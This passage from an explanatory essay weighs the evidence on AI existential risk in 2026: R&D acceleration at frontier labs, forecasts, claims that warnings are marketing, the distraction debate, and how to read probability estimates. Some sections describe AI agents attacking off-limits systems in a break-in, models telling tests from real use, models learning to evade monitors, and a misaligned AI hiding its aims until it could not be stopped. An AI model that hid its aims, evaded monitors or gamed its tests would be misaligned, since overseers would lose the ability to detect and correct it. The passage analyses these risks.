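The next year or so of data should help separate these explanations. After a one-off gain, progress would stay at its new speed or slow again, whereas a feedback loop strong enough to cause an explosion would push it well beyond double. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the second possibility very seriously, partly because METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic also withheld the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

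### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The qualifier "end-to-end" matters because AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve any faster, if the delay comes from waiting for experiments to run.

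A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The article describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that does the research itself. AI could also be a major factor even if progress continued at its usual speed, particularly if it would otherwise have slowed. Things may also have changed within the month. But the report deserves more weight as a guide to how fast the lab was moving in October, because it rested on measurements and the remark came from an interview.

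In autumn 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of options, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing between two equally likely answers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity used to drop by about 2% a year and now drops by about 14%.

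This does not show that AI is becoming capable seven times as fast, because nobody knows how much a given fall in loss adds to a model's usefulness, and the measure covers one company's models on one kind of text. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Two broader indexes of capability show no such break in the trend. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this is because models differ in how well they use a longer answer to think.

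The cause is uncertain here too. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the steep fall reflects a backlog of research and should flatten out once that backlog is used up. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president described the model released around the break as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but it is the explanation to rule out before crediting AI with the change.

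Together, the measurements make a feedback loop more believable than it was in 2025. They don't establish that the loop is strong enough to fit years of progress into months. The best-supported speed-up is about twofold, at one company, over one year.

### How far AI has spread

Outside the laboratories, AI has spread slowly, which fits the normal-technology view. Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of US employees use it daily.

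These figures measure how many firms and people use AI, so a shop that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that lets agents move money. They are a poor measure of how much authority people have given to AI, which matters more for loss of control. They also don't measure what the best models can do or how AI companies use their own models. Adoption could be low even while an intelligence explosion was under way inside three or four companies.

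The gap between test scores and usefulness also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. Forecasts that go straight from test scores to power over the world leave out this gap. Anthropic accepts much of this point and expects that even if AI research were fully automated, most people's lives would change only as fast as the remaining bottlenecks allowed, because no amount of intelligence can immediately reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

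So both pictures could be right, with rapid change in the laboratories and slow change everywhere else. That would be less safe than it sounds, because the slowness that keeps AI out of hospitals and power stations also affects the parliaments, courts and regulators that would have to respond to what the laboratories were doing.

### What forecasters expected

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel about AI-driven research. It designed this fourth wave of questions around the idea that AI improving AI might cause an explosion of capabilities, but it asked about measurable developments along the way. The table gives the median expert's answers from the institute's report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

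| Measure | Level at the time | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems | not given | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with a year's experience or less | 7% | close to 7% through 2040 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million by the end of 2030 |
| Capacity of the largest data centres worldwide | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

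These are forecasts of a fast-growing industry. If AI were about to do the work of whole research departments, one might expect value per employee to rise by much more than 40% in five years. The experts also gave only a 5% chance that, by the end of 2027, there would be three companies each worth $10 billion with no more than five full-time employees. They gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2032.

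The programming forecast proved wrong soon after the survey closed, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had not expected until 2030. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them. That makes the jump less impressive, but the forecast was still wrong about the skill that AI research most obviously needs. The forecasts about hiring and company value have not been resolved yet. Experts made them before nearly all of the evidence from 2026 appeared, and before anyone had measured a speed-up at Anthropic.

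The data-centre forecast implies growth of about 17% a year, which would be a real bottleneck if research ends up depending mainly on computing power. But chips also get more efficient, and a frontier company can take a larger share of the existing computing power.

### Whether smaller disasters would come first

Many people who expect humanity to cope are counting on a warning. Weak systems come before strong ones, so misaligned AI should cause survivable failures before it causes a fatal one. A frightened public would then demand action. For this reason, some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity.

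The Hugging Face break-in was a small test of whether there would be time to notice and respond, with mixed results. It alarmed senior people at the companies and led them to call for a slower pace. In November Pachocki proposed that each company adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's data in reply on 4 December. The response was quick by the standards of most industries, but it came after an incident that hurt nobody, and the companies had kept releasing more capable models in the meantime.

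Even if people noticed a danger, stopping AI development would not be easy. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic says this would mostly change who was ahead. It thinks a useful pause would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, but building the methods and trust took decades.

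The feedback loop shortens the time people have to respond after a warning. Suppose a minor disaster happens when AI, at the old pace, is two years from being able to take control. At double the pace people have one year, and at ten times the pace they have less than two and a half months. A legislature that takes eighteen months to pass a law would be in time only at the old pace. A government that had prepared emergency powers could order a shutdown in days, so preparation may matter more than outrage after the disaster.

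People may also learn too narrow a lesson from a failure. After the break-in, OpenAI's next model stopped attacking the off-limits targets that testers had planted beside hard tasks, but it still attacked outside systems in a different exercise. Fixing each failure is worthwhile and may help with others of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the model's underlying aim is right.

Formal alarms have a similar weakness, because they are of limited use if experts can argue for months about whether one has gone off. Anthropic has promised to treat AI research as dramatically accelerated once progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI helped much, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from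 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold at the time. When Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested the models publicly available in November for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), they found that measurement is also getting harder.

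### Failures that give no signal

People may not get an early disaster as a warning, because a misaligned system that understood its situation might behave well until they could no longer stop it. It would have a reason to do so if people would retrain it after a failure. The failures people saw would then come mostly from systems too weak or too careless to hide them, and a run of good behaviour could mean either that the problem was solved or that the systems had become better at hiding it.

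Nobody has caught a deployed model carrying out a long-term plan of this kind, but some of the abilities it would need are appearing. METR reported in November that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of ability, often because the environment looks fake or the temptation looks planted. A little extra training also helps models control what they write in their reasoning. In one experiment, it raised four models' success at following instructions about their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike those in the training. That rate is still low, and in August 2025 METR found that the leading companies' models struggled to evade monitors. Two months later, it reported that small models could learn to evade larger ones.

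Automated research could make concealment worse without any model planning it. Anthropic warns that the rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent but less well understood until people lose control. Suppose a model with a slight tendency to cheat on its tests helps write the tests for the next model. The new tests may be easier to cheat on, and the results would look better as the problem grew. Human researchers would have to check the work independently to find out, and a company might skip that check to go faster.

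However, hiding would have to work nearly every time. Companies run millions of copies of a model, and one careless copy could expose the rest. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in wrote down what they were doing and why, and investigators later read it. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power also applies here, because an AI trying to take control has to acquire things people can count, such as money, computers and passwords. An auditor can notice that a server is running a job nobody ordered without knowing anything about the AI's aims. These checks require people, or systems independent of the AI, to keep the records. They also leave less time to respond if an AI can quickly turn stolen access into something more dangerous.

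## Whether the warnings serve the companies or draw attention from present harms

Much of the evidence about frontier AI comes from the companies that build it, or from people who have worked for them. Some critics conclude that the warnings are sales talk, or an attempt to get regulation that favors the largest firms. Others object that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, which could be true even if every warning were sincere.

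### The charge of marketing

A technology that could end the world must be very powerful, so a warning about it can double as an advertisement. The timing of Coxon's resignation in September 2026 looked bad because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It sold them in November at $83 each. 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026), a Chinese news report, put the sum raised at $81.3 billion, a world record, and the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Institutions had asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer.

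Marcus thinks it has worked that way for years, and that whenever people "scream that AI is going to kill us all", venture capitalists hand over billions more. He gives no figures, and investors had a simpler reason to buy, which was revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, then to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Marcus sees good reason to think at least some of the companies believe the warnings, but complains that the alarm has made them richer and more powerful anyway.

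Anthropic's prospectus offers a partial test of whether extinction warnings are marketing, because a company that regarded extinction as a selling point would presumably put it near the front. Anthropic did warn buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, but it did so in about 94 pages of risk factors, where companies list anything that might later get them sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot", while describing recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan. Anthropic was selling investors the technology's power rather than its danger, which counts against the simple version of the claim that the warnings are marketing. Investors are still paying the company,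 however, to pursue what its staff warn about.

Anthropic also uses its reputation for caution to win customers. After Coxon's post, a spokesperson described its safeguards as among the strongest of any AI company's, The Next Web reported. Caution has also lost it business. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By September the Defense Department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. Anthropic will evidently give up some revenue on principle, but that dispute had little to do with extinction.

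Coxon does not fit the marketing theory well. Axios reported that he left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because staff must stay for six months before their shares vest. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which gives him some interest in the industry's value, but accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives was an unlikely way to raise it. His post also put the share sale at risk. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that the offering must be paused until someone could investigate Coxon's claims. The sale went ahead and demand was strong, but Coxon could not have counted on that when he posted in September.

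The warnings also long predate the share sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists Amodei and three other Anthropic leaders among the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2023 Amodei also warned Congress that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two to three years. A company might plan its marketing that far ahead, but in that case the sale explains little about why people spoke up in September.

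Many people with nothing obvious to gain from Anthropic's share price have given similar warnings. Hinton left Google so he could talk about the danger, Niekum works at a public university, and the academics in Grace's survey gave their estimates anonymously. Alarm can still benefit academics through grants, book sales and attention, and Marcus thinks people worried about doom have raised perhaps a billion dollars. These incentives are a reason for some caution about the whole field, but they don't mean its warnings are marketing for one company.

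Samuel Marks wrote that, in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. If he is right, the fear is not simply a story that executives tell impressionable junior staff. But this is one employee's impression, and the pattern could have several explanations. Senior people may see more unreleased results, or may have joined when the company mainly attracted people who were already worried. They also tend to own the most shares, so the pattern would also fit the charge that the warnings are marketing. Coxon's claim that executives admit to more fear in private would be better evidence of sincerity, since they have little reason to market to colleagues, but outsiders can't check it.

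The science writer Philip Ball makes a version of the charge that allows the warnings to be sincere. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". People who think their work is uniquely clever may find it easy to think it uniquely dangerous. This is a fair reason not to defer to insiders, and Ball is right that few journalists asked where Hubinger's figure came from. He is less convincing when he blames the industry for the extinction story, because his own examples include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the warnings of Stephen Hawking, and neither man was selling AI. He also argues that the real objection is to the framing rather than the probabilities, so his essay gives no reason to prefer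 an estimate of 1% to one of 10%.

### Rules that would suit the largest firms

On the day the 2023 extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) warned in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that industry leaders were proposing regulations that "would further cement their power". A rule that requires expensive tests and specialist lawyers costs a giant company little, but it could put a start-up out of business. Two readers of Newport's essay argued over how much this matters, and one pointed out that the price of computing power already keeps most small firms out. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a more plausible target, because a ban on releasing dangerous ones could remove cheap competitors. In December 2026 critics accused Amodei of wanting this, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026).

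The best evidence of what Anthropic wants is a draft federal bill that it circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the oversight of advanced models.

- Both bills require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves.
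- To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, with no matching instruction about the harm of releasing it.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

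Hashim prefers Anthropic's draft on security and on systems that escape containment, but considers it much the weaker bill overall.

The draft is strong evidence of self-interest, though not quite the kind that Lazar and colleagues had in mind. A company that used fear of extinction to burden its rivals would ask for strict rules, but these were lenient towards everyone. Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic wanted to protect itself after becoming a target of the executive branch. That is understandable, since the government had just cut the company off. But it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings, because anyone who thinks an AI model might kill everybody should want somebody to be able to stop it quickly.

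Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In December Amodei conceded that the clause overriding state laws was too broad and admitted that he had never read the text. But he said Anthropic had also pushed for laws stronger than California's in five other states, and had played a key part in passing the country's strongest, in Illinois.

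People also disagree about Anthropic's earlier lobbying. In 2024 Amodei wrote several alternative structures for SB 1047, a California safety bill that other large AI companies hated. He says the bill was almost certain to fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accuses Anthropic of watering down past bills. Both descriptions could fit the same amendments, since a compromise that saves a bill also weakens it. Whatever Amodei intended, Congress has not acted quickly on his proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for them outside his own company.

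### Why people who believe this keep building

Lazar and colleagues thought that industry leaders who expected their current or next systems to wipe people out should shut down their data centres immediately. They inferred that most signatories of the 2023 statement thought the danger was still far off. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, similarly suggested that most AI researchers stay in the field because at some level they regard extinction as a distant likelihood. This was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it doesn't fit Hubinger's case, since he gives extinction more than a 10% chance within ten years and still works at Anthropic.

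Newport thinks the companies are driven by ideology. He worries about a narrow class of AI agents that have hacking tools and few restrictions, and that run for days without supervision. He believes the companies could stop developing these with almost no effect on their projected revenue. He guesses that they continue because they expect superintelligence either to heal the world or to destroy it, and see themselves as its prophets. If so, the charge that they are exaggerating for profit is mostly wrong. But Anthropic disagrees with him about the revenue. Mowshowitz found that it had told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, which presumably requires agents that can work unsupervised for long periods.

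The companies answer that rivals would build advanced AI anyway. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would continue, and people would face much the same danger. Anthropic would also lose its influence over industry practice and its access to the most capable models, which its safety researchers want to study. Hashim adds that the company has long relied on being a leading developer to get policymakers in Washington to listen.

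Somebody could believe all this and still be frightened. Suppose a company's leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 12% if they keep building AI and 14% if they leave it to less careful rivals. They can consistently think that AI might kill everyone and that they should keep building it. But if their work makes rivals hurry, the risk might be 16% with them and 14% without them, and they should stop. The decision depends on a difference of a few percentage points that nobody has measured, and the people estimating it own shares that would lose much of their value if the company stopped.

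Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Each company can also point to the others in this way, so the argument would excuse all of them even if they all wanted to stop. This supports rules that bind every company much more than it justifies lobbying for weak ones.

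The best-known rejection of Anthropic's position, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came out on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. It complains that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, organised it. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of pitching self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The charge about the dropped commitments seems to me the most serious.

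The company's promise to pause regardless of what rivals did was the clearest sign that it would sacrifice a lot for safety. Such a promise was meant to keep the company from going ahead on the grounds that "rivals would build it anyway."

The signatories disagree deeply about extinction. Soares thinks it is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and Geoffrey Irving has put the risk at about 50%. Marcus knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon belongs to a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The statement is therefore not evidence for or against Hubinger's estimate. But it is evidence against the idea that extinction warnings are the company's advertising, because several of the people who believe them most firmly tried to damage its reputation just as its shares went on sale.

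### How much a motive should matter

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's unreleased models are seriously dangerous, and then an employee warns that they are. If the employee would give that warning 80% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, her estimate should rise to

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%.

Now suppose the employee profits from alarm and would give the warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real. The warning is then worthless as evidence, so her estimate should stay at 5%. A self-interested warning would justify a lower estimate only if people gave such warnings more often when there was no danger.

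A speaker's motive should therefore matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Pachocki's account of OpenAI's internal results, and much less for the Hugging Face break-in, which outsiders investigated. Admissions that hurt the speaker's interests also deserve more trust than claims that help them. For example, Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence deserves more trust than a claim that the company is more careful than its rivals, which would appeal to customers.

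The same caution applies to reassurance, which may be right but also helps to sell AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay calling existential risk an illusion, is a vice president at Google. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's warning while his department was fighting Anthropic in court.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

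Lazar and colleagues argued in 2023 that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that AI was already doing concentrated harm, and that people using it recklessly or maliciously would do a great deal of damage long before any system went rogue. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle the risks of future AI if it would not do the hard work of handling the present ones.

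Richards and colleagues argued explicitly that concern about extinction competes with other problems for limited resources, since governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose. They compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but is so unlikely that preventing it gets little money. They also thought some remedies would conflict. For example, limiting the release of open models might help prevent a rogue AI but could hinder efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies. Editors at the journal Nature urged people that year to stop talking about AI doomsday, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Marcus was still making the complaint in September 2026, when he wrote that a constant focus on the end of the world had made the situation worse.

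The asteroid comparison works only if AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Someone who put the risk at one in ten could say that present harms were the distraction. So the argument can't show that the warnings are exaggerated, at most that they have a downside, and only if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers assigned participants to read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. Participants then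 rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter if it happened. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12* |
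| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the other three rows should have been negative, but only one was. That drop, in how much people thought immediate harms would matter, narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

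The result is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make readers stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of heavy coverage, because participants answered soon after reading five headlines. They also rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, though it is hard to see how losing one's job could matter as much as the end of humanity. Perhaps the scale left too little room at the top, or the headlines had not made extinction feel real.

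In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that messages about present harms raised concern more effectively. They argued that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. Coxon's post ten months later reached far more people than any earlier warning of its kind, but that burst of attention does not yet amount to a movement.

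More importantly, a survey participant can worry about two things at once without giving anything up, but a legislative committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on facial recognition, and a foundation can't award the same grant twice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. To find out, researchers would have to compare hearings, grants or enforcement before and after the warnings became prominent, and estimate what would have happened without them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

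Arvind Narayanan, who made the distraction argument in 2023, has since withdrawn it. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion from the effect on groups that lobby for policy, and thought neither feared effect had occurred. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he wrote, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's reading, but he had no obvious reason to concede the point, since he remains sceptical of a sudden AI takeover.

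### The reaction in Washington

Politicians responded to the September warnings within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, pointed to the FRONTIER Act. Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until safety rules were in place. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, Lichtenberg reported.

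Michael rejected the warning at a defence conference in Washington that week. He said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and described Coxon's message as everybody's fears gathered into one well-written tweet. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the potential harms, but he did not estimate how great the danger was.

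The warnings brought more attention to the FRONTIER Act but did not prompt it, since its sponsors had introduced it in July. The discussion draft behind it gives a little evidence that concern over catastrophe need not push other problems aside. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 269-page text that would license independent auditors to check whether companies were handling catastrophic risks adequately, and would set up several efforts to study AI's effects on jobs. The FRONTIER Act itself would override state laws on frontier AI but leave child-safety laws alone, according to Hashim. In this case at least, legislators addressed distant and present dangers in the same bill, though they did so before Coxon's post and the alarm that followed.

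## What a 10% chance of extinction means and what it would justify

A legislator voting on one of these bills might start from Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. She would first need to know what kind of estimate it is. Even if she accepted it, she would still have to decide which precautions were worth taking.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

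If an airline's engines have failed on 50 of its last 5 million flights, an engineer can estimate the chance of failure on the next flight at about 1 in 100,000, and others can check her estimate by recounting the flights. Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction this way, because it has never happened. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help much. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the count would probably imply a very low risk, but only from current AI, whereas people are worried about more advanced AI.

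Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly he expects something. Someone who is 10% sure that an event will happen should be indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if they blindly draw the only red ball from a bag of ten. We can test a person's judgement over many forecasts by checking whether about one in ten of the things they call 10% likely happen, but this can't settle a single forecast. If everyone is alive in September 2036, Hubinger's estimate may still have been reasonable.

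Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that people who estimate these probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios. In an interview quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said the chance of AI taking over was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and he called his own estimate of 10–20% a "wild guess". In 2024 he had said that he personally put the risk above 50%, and that 10–20% allowed for the opinions of people he knew who thought it was lower.

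Nvidia's Jensen Huang complained in September 2026 that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could happen, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the Guardian. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. This explains well why a 10% chance would matter, but a carmaker could measure the car's risk on a test track, and the risk of extinction can't be measured that way.

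A single figure also hides how much the speaker doesn't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the other three sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Similarly, two experts can both say 25% when one thinks she has all the relevant evidence and the other has hardly any. Lohn suggests asking anyone who gives a figure how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He admits the answers would still be guesses, but they would help a legislator judge whether more research was likely to change the estimate.

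### Whether the estimates are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on these numbers at all. A car insurer can justify a probability with records of similar drivers. Astronomers can justify one for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to calculate how often large ones should occur. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no comparable records or tested theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call their probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a fairly worried AI expert's estimate was at least 100 times that of a fairly relaxed superforecaster.

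A good track record doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster whose only fault is that she never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a forecaster without this fault. This is a serious difficulty for anyone choosing between 1% and one in a million, but less so for a figure like Hubinger's. If someone regularly gave 10% to events whose true chance was 0.1%, fifty forecasts would probably expose the error, because his forecasts would imply about five events and most likely none would happen. But none of those fifty forecasts would be about anything much like human extinction.

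Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI because they believe it can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That may be fair in politics, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is.

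The usual reply is that nobody can avoid acting on an estimate. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sympathises somewhat with people who distrust all long-range forecasts, but writes that our actions "will often express 'bets'" about the future anyway. A government that turns down a cheap programme to reduce a danger is acting as though the danger were small or the programme useless. This is true, but the decision doesn't imply a specific probability. It suggests only that the government puts the risk somewhere between zero and the level at which it would have accepted the programme.

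Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think it would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high.

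Their argument about legitimacy is harder to answer. Hubinger can choose his own job on a hunch, but a state that limits what people may build owes them reasons they can examine. An Anthropic researcher's belief that the chance of extinction is more than 10% is not such a reason. The Hugging Face break-in might be part of one, because outsiders have investigated it.

A probability estimate is also an unreliable guide to how worried people should be. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%.

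### Putting the figures on the same scale

Estimates are easier to compare as yearly rates. If the risk *h* is the same every year, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 90% gives an *h* of about 1.05%, so Hubinger's figure is roughly 1% a year. The table lists yearly rates for some other estimates, with "more than 10%" taken as exactly 10% and the "coming decades" in the report on Hinton's interview taken as thirty years.

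| Speaker | Probability | Outcome | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | 10% | extinction | 10 years | 1.05% |
| Christiano, 2026 | 15% | irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 5.3% |
| Hinton, 2026 | 10–20% | extinction | 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | existential catastrophe | to 2070 | 0.10% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | 10% | existential catastrophe | to 2070 | 0.22% |

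Hubinger's rate is almost five times Carlsmith's from 2022, and for a narrower outcome.

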